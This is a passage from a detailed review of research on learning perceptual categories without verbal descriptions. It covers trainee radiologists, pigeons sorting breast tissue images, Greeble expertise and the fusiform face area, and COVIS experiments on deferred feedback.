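A simpler explanation for part of this is that the students had only one kind of impression, and said "know" when it was strong and "guess" when it was weak. They would still do better than chance when they said "guess", and better again when they said "know". The link with learning normal tissue is harder to explain this way, but with only 20 students, a weaker link for the guesses could easily have gone unnoticed.

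When the students thought an image was abnormal, they also had to pick the disease. They picked the right disease for 35% of the images they had correctly called abnormal, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers argue that identifying the disease requires information about a particular part of the image, so at least one of the signals must include such information. That is plausible, but the students never had to point to the abnormality, and the diseases may also differ in overall appearance.

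Asking students whether they guessed or knew is also different from asking what they went by. A student may be sure that an image is abnormal but unable to say why. Another may have noticed an unusual clump of cells but call her answer a guess because she doubts that the clump matters.

Hegdé and Bart (2018) did ask for descriptions in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*. They trained people to sort computer-generated shapes into two categories, P and Q, by giving them only examples and right answers. The trained people then explained each of their decisions in writing. One wrote that a shadow on the right side of the neck was dark for P and light for Q. Such explanations helped untrained people sort the shapes somewhat better than chance, especially when the explanations mentioned a particular place. The main comparison included only four untrained people, but it still shows that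 someone can learn a category without any description and afterwards describe it well enough to be of some use.

### Pigeons

Pigeons are a stricter test because they can't get verbal hints from a trainer or from themselves. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons on three tasks with images of breast tissue.

In the first task, the birds saw microscope images of benign and malignant tissue. After a pigeon pecked at an image several times, a blue and a yellow button appeared beside the image, one for benign and the other for malignant. If the bird pecked the right button, it got a food pellet. If not, it got nothing and saw the same image again until it chose correctly. Each bird trained on 24 images, with 144 trials a day. Four pigeons that saw the images in full colour went from 50% correct (chance) to 85% in 15 days.

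A pigeon could do this by memorising the 24 pictures, since pigeons can remember more than 1,800. The researchers therefore mixed in new images and gave food whatever the bird chose, so that it could not learn the answers during the test. The pigeons got 85% of the new images right and 87% of the familiar ones, so they had learned something that also applied to pictures they had not seen.

Levenson and colleagues changed the images to test which cues the birds were using. The malignant samples tended to be darker, with more contrast. The researchers removed the colour differences, evened out the brightness and contrast as far as they could, and trained four other pigeons on the altered images. These birds also learned the training images, but did worse than the first group on new ones, though still better than chance. Colour and brightness had therefore probably helped the first group, but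 the structure of the tissue was enough on its own. The benign image that the birds found hardest was so densely packed with cells that it resembled a sheet of cancer.

The other two tasks used small areas cut from mammograms, with 20 training images for each bird.

| Task | Familiar images, correct | New images, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant tissue under the microscope (colour) | 87% | 85% |
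| Microcalcifications present or absent | 84% | 72% |
| Benign or malignant mass | 74% | 44% |

(The first row gives the first day of testing, and the others give the average of the four days after that.)

The pigeons did not learn to classify the masses. After 80 days of training, two birds classified about 80% of the training images correctly and the other two about 60%, but none could classify new images. They had only memorised the training images. Without the test on new images, the two better birds would have seemed to have learned the task, though slowly.

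This task is hard for radiologists too, so the pigeons may have failed because the cue was too subtle for them. But they also trained on only ten masses of each kind, which may not be enough to reveal what the malignant ones have in common. Hegdé's trainees, who did learn to judge masses, trained on over a thousand mammograms. Raat and colleagues write that pigeons also could not detect cancer before it showed any visible signs, but none of these three experiments tested that.

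The pigeons' success shows that an animal can learn a medically useful category without words, but not that the category is hard to put into words. For example, pigeons learn to spot microcalcifications without being given a description, even though "a cluster of tiny white specks" describes them well.

### Feedback compared with being told

Even if feedback alone can teach a category, describing the cue might speed up learning, make the skill last longer, or make it work better on new cases.

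Hegdé's other experiments suggest that more detailed feedback saves time. In one, 11 people saw the mammogram again after each answer, with the suspicious area outlined. They needed 14.9 blocks on average, compared with 24.7 without the outline. In another, four people also read the radiologist's diagnosis and findings, with the technical terms explained. Hegdé gives their average as 10 blocks, but this can't be right, because four people with a median of 10.5 and a range of 9 to 22 must average 13. On that figure, the outline accounted for most of the saving.

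However, Hegdé did not assign people to the three experiments at random. The people who saw the outline also had a much sharper screen than those who learned from feedback alone, which could matter a great deal for seeing specks of calcium. He cautions that the results don't prove the outline was responsible.

Much of the other evidence on speed comes from adaptive perceptual training, in which a computer program chooses each image based on the speed and accuracy of the learner's previous answers. Categories the learner finds difficult appear more often, and mastered ones drop out. DiGirolamo and colleagues used such a program, in which students mastered a category by identifying it correctly three times in a row within a time limit. They report that when Krasne and colleagues used it with medical students in 2013, accuracy rose by about 13% after roughly 17 minutes of training.

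DiGirolamo and colleagues also describe quick gains from other perceptual training. In a single day, novices improved by about 20% at recognising hip fractures, and others learned to diagnose appendicitis from scans with 80% accuracy on new cases. These novices and radiologists found the same scans hard, which suggests that the two groups were using some of the same cues. But these results don't show how feedback compares with being told the cue. Krasne's students learned from a program that also showed them where the disease was, and there is no mention of a group that had only a description.

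The one-minute chick-sexing lesson took much less time than any of this training, but Biederman and Shiffrar tested it only on the pictures they had used to derive their rule. Most of the people and pigeons trained with feedback had to sort images they had never seen, so there is better evidence that their learning transfers.

Medical teachers often tell students to inspect the parts of a chest X-ray in a fixed order. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which students who had learned to do this looked at more of the image but were no better at interpreting it. Looking everywhere in order ensures that a student's eyes pass over the abnormality, but it doesn't help her recognise it. The paper also describes a study in which physician assistants who practised specific eye movements got better at finding nodules.

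The effect on retention is the hardest to judge. Hegdé tested people only at the end of training, as did DiGirolamo and colleagues, and the novice chick sexers sorted their pictures again right after the lesson. Raat and colleagues tested people a week later and found that most of the small gain had gone. If they are right that a simple strategy would have lasted longer, a description of the cue would be useful even to people who can learn without one, because they could reread it after a few weeks away from the images.

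## Greeble training and what it changes

The medical training studies measured whether people got better at sorting images. Other psychologists have tested whether training also changes how people see the things they sort. Their best-known experiments use Greebles, computer-drawn objects that Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr created in the 1990s.

Every Greeble has a vertical body with four parts sticking out of it. *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training* explains that the parts point either up or down, which determines the Greeble's "gender", and that the shape of the body determines which of five "families" it belongs to. The parts have nonsense names: a quiff, two boges and a dunth, according to Improbable Research's *Recognitions* (2012). Greebles of the same family and gender differ only in the shapes of these parts. Telling them apart is a bit like telling two people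 apart, since everyone has the same features in much the same arrangement.

Gauthier and Tarr needed new objects because almost every adult is already an expert on faces. Psychologists knew that turning a picture upside down usually hurts recognition of faces more than recognition of other objects. This could be because people are born with a mechanism for faces, or because they spend their lives telling faces apart. Comparing children with adults doesn't settle the question, since a child's brain matures while she practises. An experimenter can instead train adults who have never seen a Greeble and check whether they start to see Greebles the way they see faces.

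### Eight hours of training

Gauthier and Tarr (1997), in *Becoming a “Greeble” Expert*, compared 16 people who had gone through the training with 16 who had not. The trainees first saw examples of the genders, the families and ten individual Greebles, and learned a made-up name for each. They then did many runs of 60 trials. In each trial, the name of a gender, a family or an individual appeared, followed by a single Greeble, and the trainee answered whether the name fitted.

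Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result* that a beep followed each mistake during training. The published descriptions mention names and beeps but no advice on what to look for, so the method is close to feedback-only training.

Training ended when a person could check a Greeble's individual name about as fast and accurately as its family or gender name. This took about eight hours, or nearly 5,500 trials, spread over many days. The criterion comes from research on real experts. Most people recognise a bird as a bird faster than they recognise it as a sparrow, but Tanaka and Taylor found in 1991 that this gap shrinks when experts look at things in their own field.

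Trainees can meet the criterion without being experts, because noisy measurements may hide a real difference between the two average times. Liu and colleagues point to a 2011 study by Brants and others, whose trainees met the criterion in their first, second and eighth sessions but not in between, although nobody is an expert in the first session. Liu and colleagues argue that trainees should start out clearly slower at naming individuals, and that the gap should then shrink steadily.

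People trained on ten Greebles learn something that carries over to new ones. Tanaka (2005) cites a 1998 experiment in which trained people learned the names of new Greebles in fewer trials than novices did. But Liu and colleagues noticed that most of their own trainees forgot which Greeble was which soon after the experiment ended.

### Tests of holistic processing

Holistic processing means seeing an object as a whole, so that how you judge one part depends on the others. Tanaka and Farah devised a test of it in 1993. People learned the names of some faces and then had to choose which of two pictures showed, say, Tom's nose. The pictures showed either two noses on their own or two whole faces that were identical except for the nose. People did better with whole faces, even though the rest of the face gave no clue to the answer. They did no better with whole houses, scrambled faces or upside-down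 faces than with the parts alone.

Gauthier and Tarr adapted this test. Both groups learned the names of six new Greebles and their parts, then picked out parts shown alone, in the Greeble as they had learned it, or in the same Greeble with its upper parts turned 15 degrees towards the front. The table gives the results for upright Greebles.

| | Part alone | Whole Greeble as learned | Whole Greeble with upper parts turned |
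|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 70% correct, 2.9 seconds | 76%, 3.9 seconds | 80%, 3.6 seconds |
| Trained people | 76%, 2.0 seconds | 87%, 2.3 seconds | 86%, 2.7 seconds |

Seeing the whole Greeble raised accuracy by 6 points in untrained people and 11 points in trained people, but the two gains did not differ reliably, so the advantage is not clearly a result of training. Everyone also took longer over whole Greebles than over separate parts, so some of the extra accuracy could come from the extra time rather than from holistic processing.

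Turning some of a Greeble's parts slowed trained people by about 0.4 seconds, even when they were asked about a part that had not moved. They no longer seemed to judge each part separately. With upside-down Greebles, which they had not practised on, turning the parts did not slow them at all.

The experiment's best evidence that training changed how people see Greebles is the difference between trained and untrained people in the effect of turning the parts. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It also arose partly because untrained people were 0.3 seconds faster when the parts had been turned, which has no obvious explanation.

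Tanaka and others also gave the original test to people with at least five years' experience of real things: biologists, car enthusiasts, and people who bred, trained or judged Rottweilers. The experts and novices first learned the same pictures to the same standard. Guessing between the two pictures would give a score of 50%.

| | Part alone, correct | Part in the whole, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Biological cells | 54% | 68% |
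| Fronts of cars | 67% | 75% |
| Rottweiler faces | 62% | 65% |
| Human faces (range over the three groups) | 64–67% | 87–91% |

People recognised cells and cars somewhat holistically, though less so than human faces. But experts gained no more than novices from seeing the whole cell, car or dog. A biologist may rarely need to tell individual cells apart by eye, so the result for cells is weak evidence against the idea that holistic processing comes from practice. The results for cars and dogs are stronger evidence, because telling similar ones apart is a large part of those experts' skill.

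Another common test, the composite task, joins the top half of one face to the bottom half of another. The halves seem to fuse into a new face, which makes the top half hard to recognise until you slide them apart. Richler, Bukach and Gauthier (2009), in *Context Influences Holistic Processing of Non-face Objects in the Composite Task*, found that people with no Greeble training could show similar interference between Greeble halves, depending on how the trials were arranged. A result from this task is therefore convincing only if untrained people do the same trials and don't show the effect.

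Chua and Gauthier tested untrained people with a newer set of tests and found no holistic processing, even for symmetrical Greebles, which they describe as "arguably facelike". Earlier work with the same tests had found that holistic processing of artificial objects increased with people's experience of them. That work supports an effect of training more strongly than the 1997 experiment does, because its experimenters varied the amount of experience.

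### The fusiform face area

The fusiform face area is a small region on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun named it in 1997 and described it as a module specialised for perceiving faces. If the area responds to faces only because people are experts at recognising them, Greeble training should make it respond to Greebles.

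Gauthier, Tarr and three colleagues (1999) scanned five people before they had seen a Greeble, three times during about seven hours of training, and twice after they reached the criterion. Over the training, the average time the participants took to recognise an individual Greeble fell from 1.15 seconds to 0.45, the same time they took to recognise a Greeble's family.

The researchers first located each person's face area by comparing brain activity for faces and ordinary objects. The person then saw two faces or two Greebles in quick succession, either upright or upside down, and judged whether they were the same individual. An upside-down picture contains the same shapes as an upright one, but people are experts only on the upright version, so subtracting the activity for upside-down pictures should leave the part that depends on expertise. The Greebles in the scanner were always unfamiliar,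 so the trainees could not simply be remembering them.

At first, this difference was much larger for faces than for Greebles, but it grew for Greebles with training. In the right middle fusiform gyrus, where the effect was clearest, the gap between faces and Greebles shrank sevenfold and was no longer statistically significant. Gauthier and Tarr concluded that expertise is one reason for the area's specialisation. On their strongest interpretation, the area is used for telling similar things apart in general, and experience can tune it to any category of object.

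Five people are too few to show that the brain treats Greebles and faces alike, because a gap between the two may be large and still not be significant in so small a group. The upright-minus-inverted difference for faces also fell a little during training, though not significantly, so some of the narrowing of that gap came from the change for faces.

A second comparison is less convincing. It compared six experts, including Gauthier herself, with six novices while they just looked at the pictures. Total activity across the area in response to Greebles was almost the same in experts and novices (12.7 and 12.1). The groups differed because the experts responded much less to faces (29 compared with 78), which the researchers attributed to chance in who took part. They then used the peak response instead, which was higher for Greebles in the experts (1.61 compared with 0.96).

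Other experiments support the general idea. Brown University (2004) describes one in which electrodes recorded people's brain activity while they looked at faces and Greebles together. The Greebles weakened the response to faces only after training, as if both were competing for the same resources. Gauthier, Skudlarski and colleagues (2000) found that bird experts and car experts also had stronger responses to the things they knew about in the face area of the right hemisphere, and that people's scores on a separate recognition test predicted the strength of the response. Science News' *Keys to expertise in the brain* reports a similar result from a later study of 11 car enthusiasts.

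Radiologists may use the face area too. Liu and colleagues cite work by Bilalić and others in which activity patterns in this area distinguished X-rays from other pictures better in radiologists than in people without their training.

### Do Greebles just look like faces?

The most common objection is that a Greeble looks rather like a face. It usually has two matching parts with a third between them, and it stands upright. If people see Greebles as odd faces, the face area could respond to them without any new expertise.

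Brants and colleagues tested this in 2011 with eight trainees. According to Liu and colleagues, the face area was already more active for upright than for upside-down Greebles before training, and it remained so afterwards. Brants and colleagues encouraged some trainees to think of Greebles as living individuals and others to think of them as objects. This made no difference, and afterwards all the trainees said the Greebles had looked like faces.

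Liu and colleagues reply that these trainees probably went through the wrong one of two published versions of the training. In the 1997 version, people learn the names of ten individual Greebles. In the 1998 version, they learn twenty, mixed with ten Greebles that are never named, which makes each decision more complicated. Liu and colleagues trained eight people on each version. By the end, those on the 1997 version answered in about half a second, while those on the 1998 version took about a second, as did the trainees in the 2011 study. The face area's response to Greebles rose significantly after the 1997 version but not after the 1998 version.

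This is useful evidence that the details of training matter, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Liu and colleagues used lopsided Greebles to make them look less like faces, but in the 1997 group the face area responded more to these Greebles than to ordinary objects even before training. Liu and colleagues also tested the two groups separately, and an effect can be significant in one group of eight and not in another without the groups differing much.

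In their reply, they also argue that the difference in this area's response to upright and upside-down pictures is a poor sign of face processing. In their own experiment, it was significant in only one of twelve tests. Among 19 published results for faces, including theirs, seven showed the expected difference, two the opposite and ten neither. Gauthier and Tarr's main evidence in 1999 was this same difference. If it is too unreliable to show that Greebles look like faces, it is also too unreliable to show that expertise recruits the face area.

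Liu and colleagues found better support in a test of adaptation, in which a brain area responds less to something if it has just responded to something similar. After the 1997 training, the face area responded less to faces that followed Greebles. The result is fragile, since p was 0.04 and would have been about 0.08 if the test had allowed for an effect in either direction. They also trained a classifier to tell from activity patterns in the face area whether a person was looking at a face or a Greeble. If Greeble training made the brain respond to Greebles more as it does to faces, the classifier should have done worse afterwards, but they acknowledge that it did slightly better on some measures.

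Lochy and colleagues (2018) separated the effects of training and face-likeness more cleanly. They trained two groups on the same invented objects, which one group saw in an orientation that looked like a face and the other saw upside down. After training, the brain's automatic response to a change of individual grew slightly, and only in the group that saw the face-like orientation. This suggests that both sides are partly right, since the effect required training but appeared only with objects that already resembled a face.

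### How far the expertise account reaches

In 2007, Elinor McKone, Nancy Kanwisher and Brad Duchaine reviewed experiments on several kinds of expertise and concluded that the evidence strongly favours a mechanism specific to faces. They argued that objects of expertise do not reliably produce the holistic effects that faces do, and that the experiments by Tanaka and others with cars and dogs fit this pattern. Rhodes, Byatt and colleagues tested people on butterflies and moths in *Is the Fusiform Face Area Specialized for Faces, Individuation, or Expert Individuation?* and also favoured a face-specific explanation.

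Tarr and Gauthier (2000) had already replied to earlier comparisons of this kind. People normally recognise a face as a particular person but a chair just as a chair, and they have far more practice with faces. An experiment that compares faces with chairs therefore cannot separate the effects of what the object is, how specifically people identify it and how expert they are, unless it varies each separately.

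Supporters of the expertise account have also narrowed its claims. Bukach, Gauthier and Tarr (2006) doubt that all kinds of expertise use the same processes, and say that expertise is worth studying whether or not it works like face recognition. Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account of its Specialization*, writes that the account never predicted that every kind of expertise would activate face areas. Skill with letters or musical notation, for example, involves other parts of the brain, and reading a note does not require telling it apart from thousands of similar ones.

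Limiting the account to certain kinds of expertise is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test. If a group of experts shows no holistic processing and no response in the face area, the account's supporters can say that this was the wrong kind of expertise, unless they have specified in advance which kinds should produce these effects. The 1999 paper's claim about "any object category" was bolder and easier to test.

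### People who cannot recognise faces

Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, is a severe difficulty in recognising faces. Some people have it from childhood and others acquire it through brain damage. If face recognition is just a general skill at telling similar things apart, people with prosopagnosia should also struggle to tell Greebles apart.

Duchaine and others (2004) trained Edward, a man with severe lifelong prosopagnosia, and found that he learned Greebles normally. Rezlescu, Duchaine and others (2014) reported the same for two people whose prosopagnosia came from brain damage. In *Acquired Prosopagnosia Is Not due to a General Impairment in Fine-Grained Recognition*, Busigny and Rossion (2010) also argue against explaining the condition as a general difficulty in telling similar-looking things apart.

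Earlier cases supported the same conclusion. Farah and others asked a patient, LH, to recognise faces and spectacle frames he had seen before. He scored about 65% on both, while other people scored about 85% on faces and 70% on frames, so his deficit was much larger for faces. Another patient, WJ, recognised sheep's faces much better than human faces, although most people find sheep harder.

Gauthier and others objected that accuracy can hide a problem. They tested two people with prosopagnosia who named objects as accurately as other people but slowed down far more as the names became more specific. This objection matters less for Greeble training, because trainers measure speed as well as accuracy.

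A stronger reply is that people can learn Greebles without seeing them as wholes. With only ten or twenty to remember, someone could identify each one by the shape of its quiff or dunth. In 2012 Bukach and others used a similar argument to question whether normal Greeble learning rules out a general deficit. But if people can reach the criterion by checking parts, reaching it doesn't show that anyone has acquired a face-like skill. Supporters of the expertise account then have to rely on the tests of holistic processing, which are the weakest part of their evidence.

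One case does suggest that recognising faces and recognising Greebles use some of the same brain resources. Behrmann and others trained SM, a man who had difficulty recognising both objects and faces after a brain injury. He became better at recognising Greebles, though not as good as other people, and worse at recognising faces. His brain had little healthy tissue to spare, so some of the resources it had used for faces may have been redirected to Greebles. He is only one patient, and his injury may have left his brain organised in an unusual way.

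### Network models of the dispute

Researchers can choose what a neural network is trained on, whereas they can't raise a person without faces. Garrison Cottrell and others used networks to explain why a face area might take on new kinds of expertise. A network that has to name each person must exaggerate the small differences between faces, which a network that only has to tell faces from cups can ignore. The exaggeration carries over to new objects, so a network that has learned to name individuals learns new fine distinctions faster. *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?* (2016) extends the idea with a model in which skill with faces and skill with objects become more closely related as experience grows, because the same learned features help with both.

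Kanwisher, Pranjul Gupta and Katharina Dobs reached an opposing conclusion in 2023. They compared how well networks trained to recognise faces and networks trained to recognise many kinds of object could learn fine distinctions within other categories. The object-trained networks learned them better. If the face area is tuned to faces, they argue, it would be an unlikely place for the brain to learn about cars or Greebles.

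Both results could be right because they come from different comparisons. Practice at telling faces apart may prepare a network for Greebles better than practice at telling faces from cups, but less well than practice on hundreds of kinds of object. The 2023 result also shows where it would be most efficient to learn a new category, which may not be where the brain learns it. An area that already responds to symmetrical things with parts in a fixed arrangement might learn Greebles even if another area could learn them better.

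*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes networks that developed some face processing after training on objects alone. This counts against the idea that face processing must begin with a mechanism made for faces. But a general mechanism can later become specialised, so the finding is compatible with an adult brain that has an area mainly for faces.

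### What trainees could say about Greebles

Greebles, unlike mammograms, were designed, so the cues that separate them are known. The direction of the parts shows the gender, and the shape of the body shows the family. Anyone could write a description of each of the ten individuals from the shapes of its parts.

A trained person may not use the cues that separate the Greebles. She may begin by checking the quiff and the dunth and end by recognising the whole arrangement, as the 1997 experiment suggests. Turning a boge by 15 degrees slowed trained people down even when they were judging another part. Their response times don't show whether they knew that the boge's angle mattered.

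Brants and Liu, with their respective colleagues, both asked their trainees about Greebles, but not in a way that shows whether they could explain how they told one from another. Liu and colleagues asked what the Greebles looked like and whether they had ever seemed face-like. A trainee could truthfully answer that a Greeble looks like a little man with horns without saying how she tells it from its relatives. The training clearly changes how quickly people recognise Greebles and probably changes how they see them, but it remains unclear whether they could put that change into words.

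People trained to recognize Greebles may find it difficult to describe how they tell them apart. Irving Biederman, who had found the chick sexers' cue, and Peter Kalocsai argued in 1997 that people struggle to describe how similar faces differ, but rarely have this trouble with other objects. If Greeble training makes people see Greebles as they see faces, their descriptions should get worse, or at least no better, as their recognition improves.

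Researchers could test this by asking people to describe the same Greebles before and after training, and counting how often a stranger could use each description to pick the right Greeble out of its family. To find out whether the trainees' descriptions matched the features they relied on, the researchers could then change parts the trainees had mentioned and parts they had not, and see which changes slowed the trainees down.

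## Laboratory tests of whether learners can state the category they have learned

People may be unable to describe a category they have learned because it is hard for anyone to describe or because they lack the words. To separate these possibilities, psychologists design pairs of categories that use the same kind of picture but differ in how easy the boundary is to state. A simple verbal rule describes the boundary of a rule-based category, while the boundary of an information-integration category depends on combining two or more dimensions in a way that is hard to put into words.

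### Two ways to sort the same lines

Imagine an experiment with straight lines that vary in length and tilt. In the rule-based version, long lines belong to category A and short lines to category B. If the cut is at 150 pixels, the boundary is

A if length > 150

and tilt makes no difference. In the information-integration version, a line belongs to A if it is steep enough for its length:

A if tilt > 0.36 × length

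where tilt is in degrees from the horizontal. On a graph of tilt against length, this boundary is a diagonal. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, used lines with a diagonal of this slope.

For example, two lines might both tilt at 60 degrees, one 100 pixels long and the other 200. Under the rule, the short line is a B and the long one is an A. Under the diagonal, a 100-pixel line is an A if it tilts more than 36 degrees, and a 200-pixel line is an A if it tilts more than 72 degrees, so the short line is an A and the long one is a B.

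The formula states the diagonal boundary exactly, but nobody can apply it by eye, because length and tilt have no common unit. If the dimensions were a rectangle's height and width, a diagonal boundary could be described as "taller than it is wide". Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, therefore require the dimensions of an information-integration category to be incommensurable, as length and tilt are. Their example is deciding whether an X-ray shows a tumour, since radiologists can only partly describe how they do it.

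A rule-based category can also involve two dimensions, as in "short, steep lines are A". The learner decides separately whether the line is short and whether it is steep, then combines the two answers.

People can also do fairly well on the diagonal task with a simple rule. Edmunds and colleagues used lines that formed four clusters: short As, long Bs, medium-length As and medium-length Bs. Someone who called the shorter lines A and the longer ones B would get nearly all the short and long lines right and half of the medium ones, or about 75% overall. A score of 75% is therefore no evidence that someone has learned the diagonal.

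### COVIS and its predictions

In *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning*, Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues (1998) proposed that people learn categories with two systems, which compete to decide the answer. The theory is known as COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems".

The verbal system tests rules. A learner might start with "steep lines are A", hold this rule in working memory and see whether the feedback supports it. If it keeps failing, she switches her attention to another rule and tests that.

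The implicit system, which Ashby and Valentin call procedural, gradually links groups of similar pictures to particular responses. When an answer turns out to be right, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that were active when the learner responded. These connections stay active for only a few seconds, so the feedback has to come quickly. Learners begin with rules, and the procedural system takes over if no rule works well enough.

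The theory predicts that delaying feedback will disrupt information-integration learning but not rule-based learning, because a learner can keep a rule in mind while waiting. It also predicts that learning without any feedback will be possible only for rule-based categories, and that a second task that occupies working memory will harm rule-based learning more than information-integration learning.

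Ashby and Valentin report that people can learn some rule-based categories without feedback, but that there is no evidence they can learn information-integration categories this way. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) tested feedback delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. Even the shortest delay impaired information-integration learning, while rule-based learning withstood the longest.

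*Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning* (2004), by Maddox, Ashby, Ing and Pickering, reports a key experiment on working memory. Some learners had to do a memory task immediately after each sorting trial. Others had 2.5 seconds to think before the memory task began, and a third group had no memory task. Rule-based learning was significantly worse in the first group than in either of the others. COVIS predicts this result if learners need a moment after feedback to decide whether to keep their rule.

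### Feedback after every six answers

Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014), in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, tested a more severe delay in feedback, and Edmunds and colleagues later repeated their experiment. Eighty-six students sorted 600 rectangles that varied in size and in how densely green dots filled them. For half the students, the category depended only on size. For the other half, a diagonal boundary separated the categories, so both size and density mattered.

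Some students heard a high tone after each right answer and a low tone after each wrong one. The others gave six answers without hearing any tones, then heard all the high tones followed by all the low ones, so they knew how many answers they had got right but not which ones.

Over the last 100 trials, deferring the feedback lowered accuracy on the diagonal task from 82% to 71%, but on the size task only from 85% to 84%. These figures exclude 11 students who scored below 60%, eight of whom were learning the diagonal task with deferred feedback, so the real effect was probably larger.

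Going by the published distributions, someone who sorted these rectangles by size alone would get about 77% right, which is more than the 71% that students got with deferred feedback. Those students may not have learned to combine size and density. Students with immediate feedback averaged 82%, so at least some of them did learn to combine the two.

But deferring the feedback also made it less informative. A student testing the rule "big ones are B" could still learn that it had worked four times out of six, but a student trying to learn which response went with which picture could not tell which pictures she had got wrong. Edmunds and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Even someone with only one learning system might do worse on the diagonal task because the feedback contained less of the information she needed.

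### The objection from difficulty

Critics of COVIS point out that the diagonal task requires attention to two dimensions, while the usual rule-based task requires attention to only one. The diagonal task may simply be harder, and deferred feedback may impair learning more on harder tasks. In 2019 Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky tested this, using lines instead of dots, by adding a two-part rule that people can state but that also depends on both dimensions. Deferred feedback impaired learning of the two-part rule as much as learning of the diagonal, as the critics expected.

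Edmunds and colleagues repeated this comparison with lines and then with dots.

| Pictures and boundary | Feedback after each answer | Feedback after six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, two-part rule and diagonal combined | 82% | 71% |
| Lines, two-part rule (second experiment) | 82% | 74% |
| Dots, two-part rule | 76% | 72% |
| Dots, diagonal | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, two-part rule (repeat) | 75% | 72% |
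| Dots, diagonal (repeat) | 82% | 70% |

When the pictures were lines, deferring the feedback harmed both kinds of learning about equally. When they were dots, it harmed learning of the diagonal much more, as COVIS predicts, and this result was found twice. COVIS does not explain why the kind of picture should matter, and the difficulty account does not explain why the diagonal suffered more than a rule that also had two parts.

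Edmunds and colleagues suggest that learners may have used a single dimension when they were supposed to learn the two-part rule with dots. The scores fit this suggestion. Someone using size alone would get between 73% and 80% right, depending on how often each combination of size and density came up, and the students with immediate feedback got 75% or 76%. If they had learned only a simple rule, deferred feedback would have had little to disrupt. The researchers object that learners should then have used a single dimension for the diagonal too, and with immediate feedback they did not.

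A diagonal boundary on the experimenter's graph doesn't guarantee that a category is hard to state, and the one in these later dot experiments may have been easier to describe than intended. Le Pelley and colleagues had already warned that size and density might combine into a new dimension that people could notice directly. One candidate is the number of dots. The Bs were larger or denser than the As, so by the researchers' own formulas a typical B had around 1,800 to 2,100 lit pixels and a typical A 900 to 1,000. Someone who used the rule "lots of dots means B" would get roughly 94% right, almost as many as with the best possible boundary. If learners had used this rule, COVIS would predict that deferred feedback did little harm, yet their accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points, so perhaps few of them noticed it.

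### State-trace analysis

Another objection to these experiments is that a distraction could slow learning on both tasks and still seem to harm only diagonal learning. Suppose people score 90% on a rule-based task and 80% on a diagonal one after an hour's practice, but 89% and 70% after half an hour. A distraction that had the same effect as losing half an hour's practice would lower the scores from 90% and 80% to 89% and 70%, so a second learning system isn't needed to explain that pattern.

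State-trace analysis is a way to test for this pattern. The researcher plots scores on one task against scores on the other, with one point for each condition. If both scores depend on a single underlying quantity, such as how much people have learned, the points should lie on one rising curve. If they stray from such a curve by more than random error, at least two quantities must be involved. Newell, Dunn and Kalish published a statistical test for this in 2010.

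Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, applied the method to an experiment in which learners had to swap their response buttons after training. The swap lowered scores on the diagonal categories more than on the rule-based ones, as COVIS predicts for a system that links pictures to responses. But the points after the swap lay close to the same curve as those from training, so the result was not evidence for two systems.

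They also ran four experiments on feedback. In the first, a masking pattern filled the delay between answer and feedback, and the delay harmed diagonal learning more than rule-based learning. This time the points did not fit a single curve, which is evidence against the simplest single-system account. But the difference disappeared when they used a fixed pattern that looked less like the pictures. According to COVIS, what the learner sees during the delay should not matter, because the connections lose their activity either way.

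The original mask may have interfered with learners' memory of the picture they had just judged. *反馈延迟对信息整合类别学习的影响*, a Chinese study of delayed feedback, supports this explanation. It found that the harm depended on how precisely people could represent the picture, and its state-trace test also rejected a single curve (p = .03). Such a test can show that more than one quantity varied, but not which ones. One could be how well learners remember the picture, which need not involve a separate learning system.

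### Which rule was the learner using?

Researchers usually infer a learner's strategy from her answers. They fit a vertical or horizontal boundary to her last hundred or so responses, then one that can slope at any angle. If the sloping boundary fits clearly better, they infer that she was using the procedural system. But if she was using the rule "short, steep lines are A", her boundary has a corner, and a sloping line may approximate it better than a vertical one. A researcher who hasn't considered two-part rules could then conclude that she was using a strategy she couldn't state, although she could state it easily.

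In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2015) showed that the strategy researchers inferred in a widely used information-integration task depended heavily on which models they considered and what data they collected. Edmunds and colleagues left out this kind of model-based analysis because they thought it would misclassify too many people.

Researchers also cannot assume that people use the best strategy for the task they are given. *Asking the right questions*, a review of these methods, describes healthy volunteers who at first tried to learn consciously in a task that favours procedural learning. Some evidence cited in *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* suggests that people tend to use similar simple rules whatever the task requires.

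Ashby, one of the originators of COVIS, now accepts that people stick to rules more than the theory assumed. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) describes a task in which the two categories overlapped so much that even the best diagonal boundary was only 69% accurate. The best simple rule was 56% accurate, barely better than guessing. Even so, about seven in ten people seemed to keep to a simple rule until the end, which in one version came after 2,400 trials. Only ten people took part, but Ashby cites other experiments in which people were more likely to keep to a rule when the categories overlapped more.

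### Two requirements for calling knowledge unconscious

Asking someone what she has learned is a more direct test, but her answer is informative only if the question is good. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets out two requirements for concluding that someone is unaware of what she has learned.

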